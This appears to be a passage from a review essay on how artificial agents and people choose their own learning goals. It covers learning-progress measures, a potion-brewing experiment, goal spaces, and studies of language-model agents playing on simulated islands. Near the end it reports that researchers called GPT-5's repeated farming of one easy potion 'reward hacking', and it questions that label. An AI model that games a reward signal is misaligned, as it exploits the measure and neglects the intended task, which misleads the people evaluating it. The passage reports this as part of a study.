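| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
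|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The agent chooses B because it has little left to learn about A, and practising C has achieved nothing so far. When its success at B levels off, progress there drops to zero and the agent moves on. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent would also return to A if its success there began to fall. In the six-state world, the agent would soon drop "show the third picture" as a goal, because its success rate would stay at about one in eight however much it practised. LEXA would have kept practising that goal because it drew its practice goals at random.

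The agent also has to try other goals occasionally, or it would never notice that C had become possible. If it spends 20% of its attempts on random goals and divides the rest in proportion to progress, B gets 87% of the attempts and the other two get about 7% each. The estimates of progress are also noisy. With 20 attempts in each period, B improves from four successes to eight. An agent whose true success rate stayed at 30% would see a rise at least that large about one time in nine. More attempts would make the estimates more reliable, but an agent with thousands of goals can't make many at each.

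A worse problem is that C could be either impossible or nearly solved. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a combination lock. Someone who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 combinations has made a lot of progress, but their success rate is still zero.

### How people choose among potions

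To find out whether people keep track of this hidden progress, Molinaro and colleagues had 175 university students play a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. Four of the potions needed two of the four available ingredients in the right order, so each had 12 possible recipes. The other two needed all four ingredients in the right order, so each had 24. A correct guess filled the flask. Players earned nothing extra for success, and nobody told them that a test on all the potions would follow.

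The researchers defined latent learning progress as

LLP(g) = 1 − (different recipes tried for g) / (possible recipes for g)

and set it to 0 once the player had found the recipe. Despite its name, the number measures how much of the search remains. A player who has tried nine of the 12 recipes without success has an LLP of 0.25 and a one in three chance of success with the next new recipe. Ordinary learning progress would still be zero.

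They then modelled the chance of choosing a potion as

P(g) = exp(Σ_f β_f V_f(g)) / Σ_h exp(Σ_f β_f V_f(h))

where V_f(g) is the current estimate of some factor f for potion g, such as past success or LLP, and β_f is the weight that the player gives it. The sum in the denominator covers all six potions. The table shows each model's average responsibility, which indicates how much of the participants' behaviour it accounted for.

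| Factors in the model | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Success and latent learning progress | 0.63 |
| Success, latent learning progress and shared recipes | 0.22 |
| Success and ordinary learning progress | 0.12 |
| Success and shared recipes | 0.04 |
| Success alone | 0.00 |

In the best model, the weights for success and LLP were both negative on average, so people tended to choose potions they couldn't yet make but were close to working out.

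The experiment also connects goal choice to decomposition. One of the two four-ingredient potions combined the recipes of two simpler ones, and people learned it in 16.7 attempts on average, compared with 22.1 for the other. Noticing the shared parts helped people learn the recipe faster, which changed which potion looked nearly solved. The model that also let shared recipes influence choice directly explained fewer people's choices, so shared recipes probably affected choice mostly through learning.

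Molinaro and colleagues designed the game to separate the two measures, so it was well suited to latent progress. A recipe never changed, the feedback was always right, and the number of recipes was small and known. In an open world, an agent rarely knows how many solutions it has left to try, so it can't calculate the fraction. Molinaro and colleagues recommend the measure for artificial agents but acknowledge that it needs a more general definition. They also point out that people often invent goals, whereas these players picked from a menu.

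### Where the possible goals come from

Whatever rule an agent uses to choose goals, it needs a set of possible goals to choose from, called a goal space. Designers have tried four main kinds, and each leaves them a different part of the work to do.

| Goal space | A goal in the six-state world | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | be in state 4 | the features and the test of success |
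| Learned latent states | match the latent state for "in 5, with the prize in view" | the training method and a measure of distance |
| Programs | visit 2, then reach 5 or 6 without entering 1 | the basic operations and the ways to combine them |
| Language | find out whether the prize ever moves | human text, and often a prompt |

Hand-designed features make success easy to check, but the agent can't pursue anything the features leave out. Learned latent states cover whatever the agent has seen, including situations it can't bring about. Latent states can also make the success test unreliable, as when LEXA's robot matched its arm to the goal image but ignored the object.

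With programs, an agent can combine old goals into new ones, so the number of possible goals grows quickly. In the six-state world, "be in one of these states" gives 62 different goals, leaving out the empty set and the set of all six. "Reach one set, then another" gives 62 × 62 = 3,844. Most of these goals are pointless, so the agent needs a better rule for choosing among them.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose to apply empowerment to the agent's own library of programs, which may include goals. If Z is the library, ω is a series of changes to it and Z′ is the result, its score is

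max I(Z′; ω | Z)

A library scores well if the agent can turn it into many different libraries in a predictable way. In the proposal's example, an agent that plays melodies combines a program for repeating notes with one for playing the notes of a chord in turn, and gets a program for repeated arpeggios. A single network that could produce any melody would score badly if small changes to it had unpredictable effects. New programs must also prove useful in a task before they enter the library, and in the example those tasks come from outside the agent. No experiments have tested the proposal yet.

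Language can express the widest range of goals, because anything a person can describe can become a goal. But a language model has learned from text which goals people usually describe, so it is hard to tell whether it is forming new goals or reproducing goals from its training text.

### Goals and states that form together

These approaches all assume that the agent first represents its world and then picks goals within that representation. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that goals and representations depend on each other and should form together. It defines an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference order over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if the goal ranks them equally, and a "telic state" is a complete set of equivalent distributions.

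One example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. If the walker only wants to get there, all six belong to a single telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form one telic state and the rest form another. The new goal gives the walker a reason to distinguish between routes that were previously equivalent.

In the six-state world, an agent in state 3 that doesn't know where the prize is can go straight to the right-hand room and look, or read the sign first. If the goal is to find the prize within four steps, both plans always succeed, so they belong to the same telic state. If the limit is two steps, going straight to the room works half the time and reading the sign first never works, so they belong to different telic states. The pictures on the screen don't affect whether the agent meets either goal, so it can ignore them without having to learn that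 they are noise.

Amir and colleagues also address a circularity in goal choice. If an agent's goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to choose its goals. They suggest judging a goal by the representation it creates, and in particular by whether the agent can reach every telic state through a series of small policy changes, each with a KL divergence of at most δ. If a telic state is too far away, their algorithm adds an intermediate one. In a simulation, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and tries to finish near position 2 while avoiding −2. When the target moves to 2.5, the required policy change exceeds δ, so the algorithm adds an intermediate telic state. This is a kind of decomposition, though the intermediate state is a stage in learning rather than a position the agent passes through on its way to the target.

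The proposal only partly explains where goals come from, because the algorithm needs a goal to start with and only modifies it. Ease of reach is also too weak a standard by itself. An agent that is indifferent to everything has just one telic state and is always in it, so it would meet the standard perfectly. Amir and colleagues therefore balance ease of reach against how finely a goal distinguishes experiences, but someone has to set that balance. They demonstrate the proposal only with small illustrations, such as the walk along the line, and describe their predictions about the brain as speculative.

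### Thirteen agents on an island

Language-model agents already have a vast stock of possible goals, so researchers can leave them alone and see what they do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tried this at MIT by putting 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each. Each island had platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position of every object as text and could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its notes and programs.

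The agents received instructions but no task. A persona file described each agent as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and other files contained instructions for recording events and techniques. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to "continue doing whatever you want to do."

The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns on the ground with cubes and held simplified games of basketball and bowling. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire. They started from the same conditions, but their histories diverged. Agent 12 never climbed onto a raised platform, and spent most of its time drawing figures such as a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session it would review a list of what it had already drawn and choose something new, which works like a novelty reward stored in writing. Another agent arranged eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all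 the way round without touching the ground.

Some agents also set their own tests of success, which designers usually provide. Agent 10 recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then noticed that the catches were too quick for the cube to have been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues present such episodes as behavioural signs of play and leave open whether the agents experience anything.

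Long routes also required planning. Agent 9 couldn't get onto the Spire by throwing or placing a cube from below, so it carried the rock to a neighbouring platform, stacked cubes on it and jumped from the top. Its notes eventually contained a ten-step route with coordinates. The agent had chosen the Spire and worked out the steps itself, with no separate manager or list of options.

### What the agents learned

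After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four one-hour tasks on a fresh island. They compared it with 13 new agents that had the same model but only blank memory templates.

| Task | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
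| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from agent 2's memory and compared the edited agent with an intact copy, in five runs per task. The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but an agent can create more cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. Without its notes on this technique, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other three scores didn't change.

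Some of the agents' notes were false. Agent 7 wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this belief made its towers significantly taller. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, which explains why it stayed on the ground. An agent that chooses its own goals also chooses which of its beliefs to test, so a false belief like this can keep it from trying the action that would disprove the belief.

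Several agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers didn't know that their simulator allowed this, because an AI coding assistant had added the effect while writing the code. When they removed the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. Removing it also led the agent to put more objects there, probably because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of placing them.

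These experiments are strong evidence that the agents learned useful things from activities nobody had assigned. They don't show that choosing goals freely is the best way to learn, because no other group spent the same 30 hours on assigned exercises or random activities. The edits also concern skills more than goals, since the researchers chose every test task.

### People and models with the same menu

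Language models seem to choose a much narrower range of goals than people do in the potion game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026) tested five models on a text version of the game, 50 times each, and compared the results with those of the original 175 people. One of the models, Centaur, had received extra training on data from psychology experiments. The study measured the variety of chosen goals by entropy with natural logarithms, so a player who chose all six potions equally often would score ln 6, or about 1.79.

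| Player | Variety of goals | Chose the same goal again | Success during free choice | Success on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and made it repeatedly. Its test score was not much above one sixth, the score a player would get by learning a single recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always favoured the first potion on the list and kept choosing it even though its attempts usually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and learned nearly every recipe, but its performance varied less between runs than people's did between individuals.

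Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour reward hacking. The label may be too harsh, because success was the only feedback the game gave and nobody had told the players to learn all the recipes. Eight of the 175 people also stuck to a few potions they could make. But most people, unlike GPT-5, treated the unsolved potions as worth solving without being asked.

The researchers tried several ways to make the models behave more like humans. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's success to 99% but reduced its variety to 0.04, so it exploited its one solution more efficiently. The same request brought Gemini's variety to 1.70. Telling models to act like the students in the original study had little consistent effect, and replacing the potions with invented words didn't change the overall result. All five models are older than Claude Opus 4.7, so the results are weak evidence about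 the newest systems.

But Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies. On the island, where it had the curious persona, a memory and a world full of objects, it showed the same signs of play as Opus 4.7, though less strongly. In the potion game, it hardly looked beyond the first item on the menu. The same model can therefore seem curious or rigid depending on its surroundings and instructions.

### Formed or recalled?

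In the clearest case of recalled goals, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*) gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files and asked it to invent and solve its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the model's training data. The agent didn't explore its files unless the prompt encouraged it to. If it forgot to write down what it had done, it often proposed the same task again. Storing each task with its actions and outcome gave the most varied goals. The study is qualitative and covers one small model, but it shows how much an agent's apparent interests can depend on its prompt and memory.

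Many goals on the island, such as bowling, constellations and a Christmas tree made of cubes, also came from human culture that the model had read about. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, since the agents learned facts about a world they had never seen. The agents did gain that knowledge on the island, but this doesn't show where their goals came from. An agent can borrow the idea of basketball and still have to discover how to throw a cube through a ring there. The agents formed their own goals in the sense that nobody specified each one, but they built them largely from familiar human activities.

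The control runs help separate the model's effect from that of its instructions. Five Opus 4.7 agents ran with a much shorter system prompt that left out the persona of a curious, easily bored character. They took up about as wide a range of activities as the original 13, so the persona wasn't necessary. It wasn't sufficient either, since five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 had the full persona and did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern on the ground. This suggests that the tendency comes largely from the model's training, although the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also ran in different coding software.

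The controls don't rule out other explanations. The agents without the persona still had the memory templates, with instructions to record techniques, mark hypotheses and note what would confirm them, which is close to asking them to experiment. They also still got the message about doing whatever they wanted. A language model classified the activities using a fixed list, so it could have missed differences that the list didn't cover.

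Researchers could test the source of the goals more directly by editing the notes that guide them. If agent 12 is following a novelty rule stored in memory, it should draw the butterfly and the sailboat again after someone deletes them from its list of finished drawings. Removing the templates, or replacing the ring and cubes with objects that have no counterpart in human games, would show how much of the variety remains without those cues.
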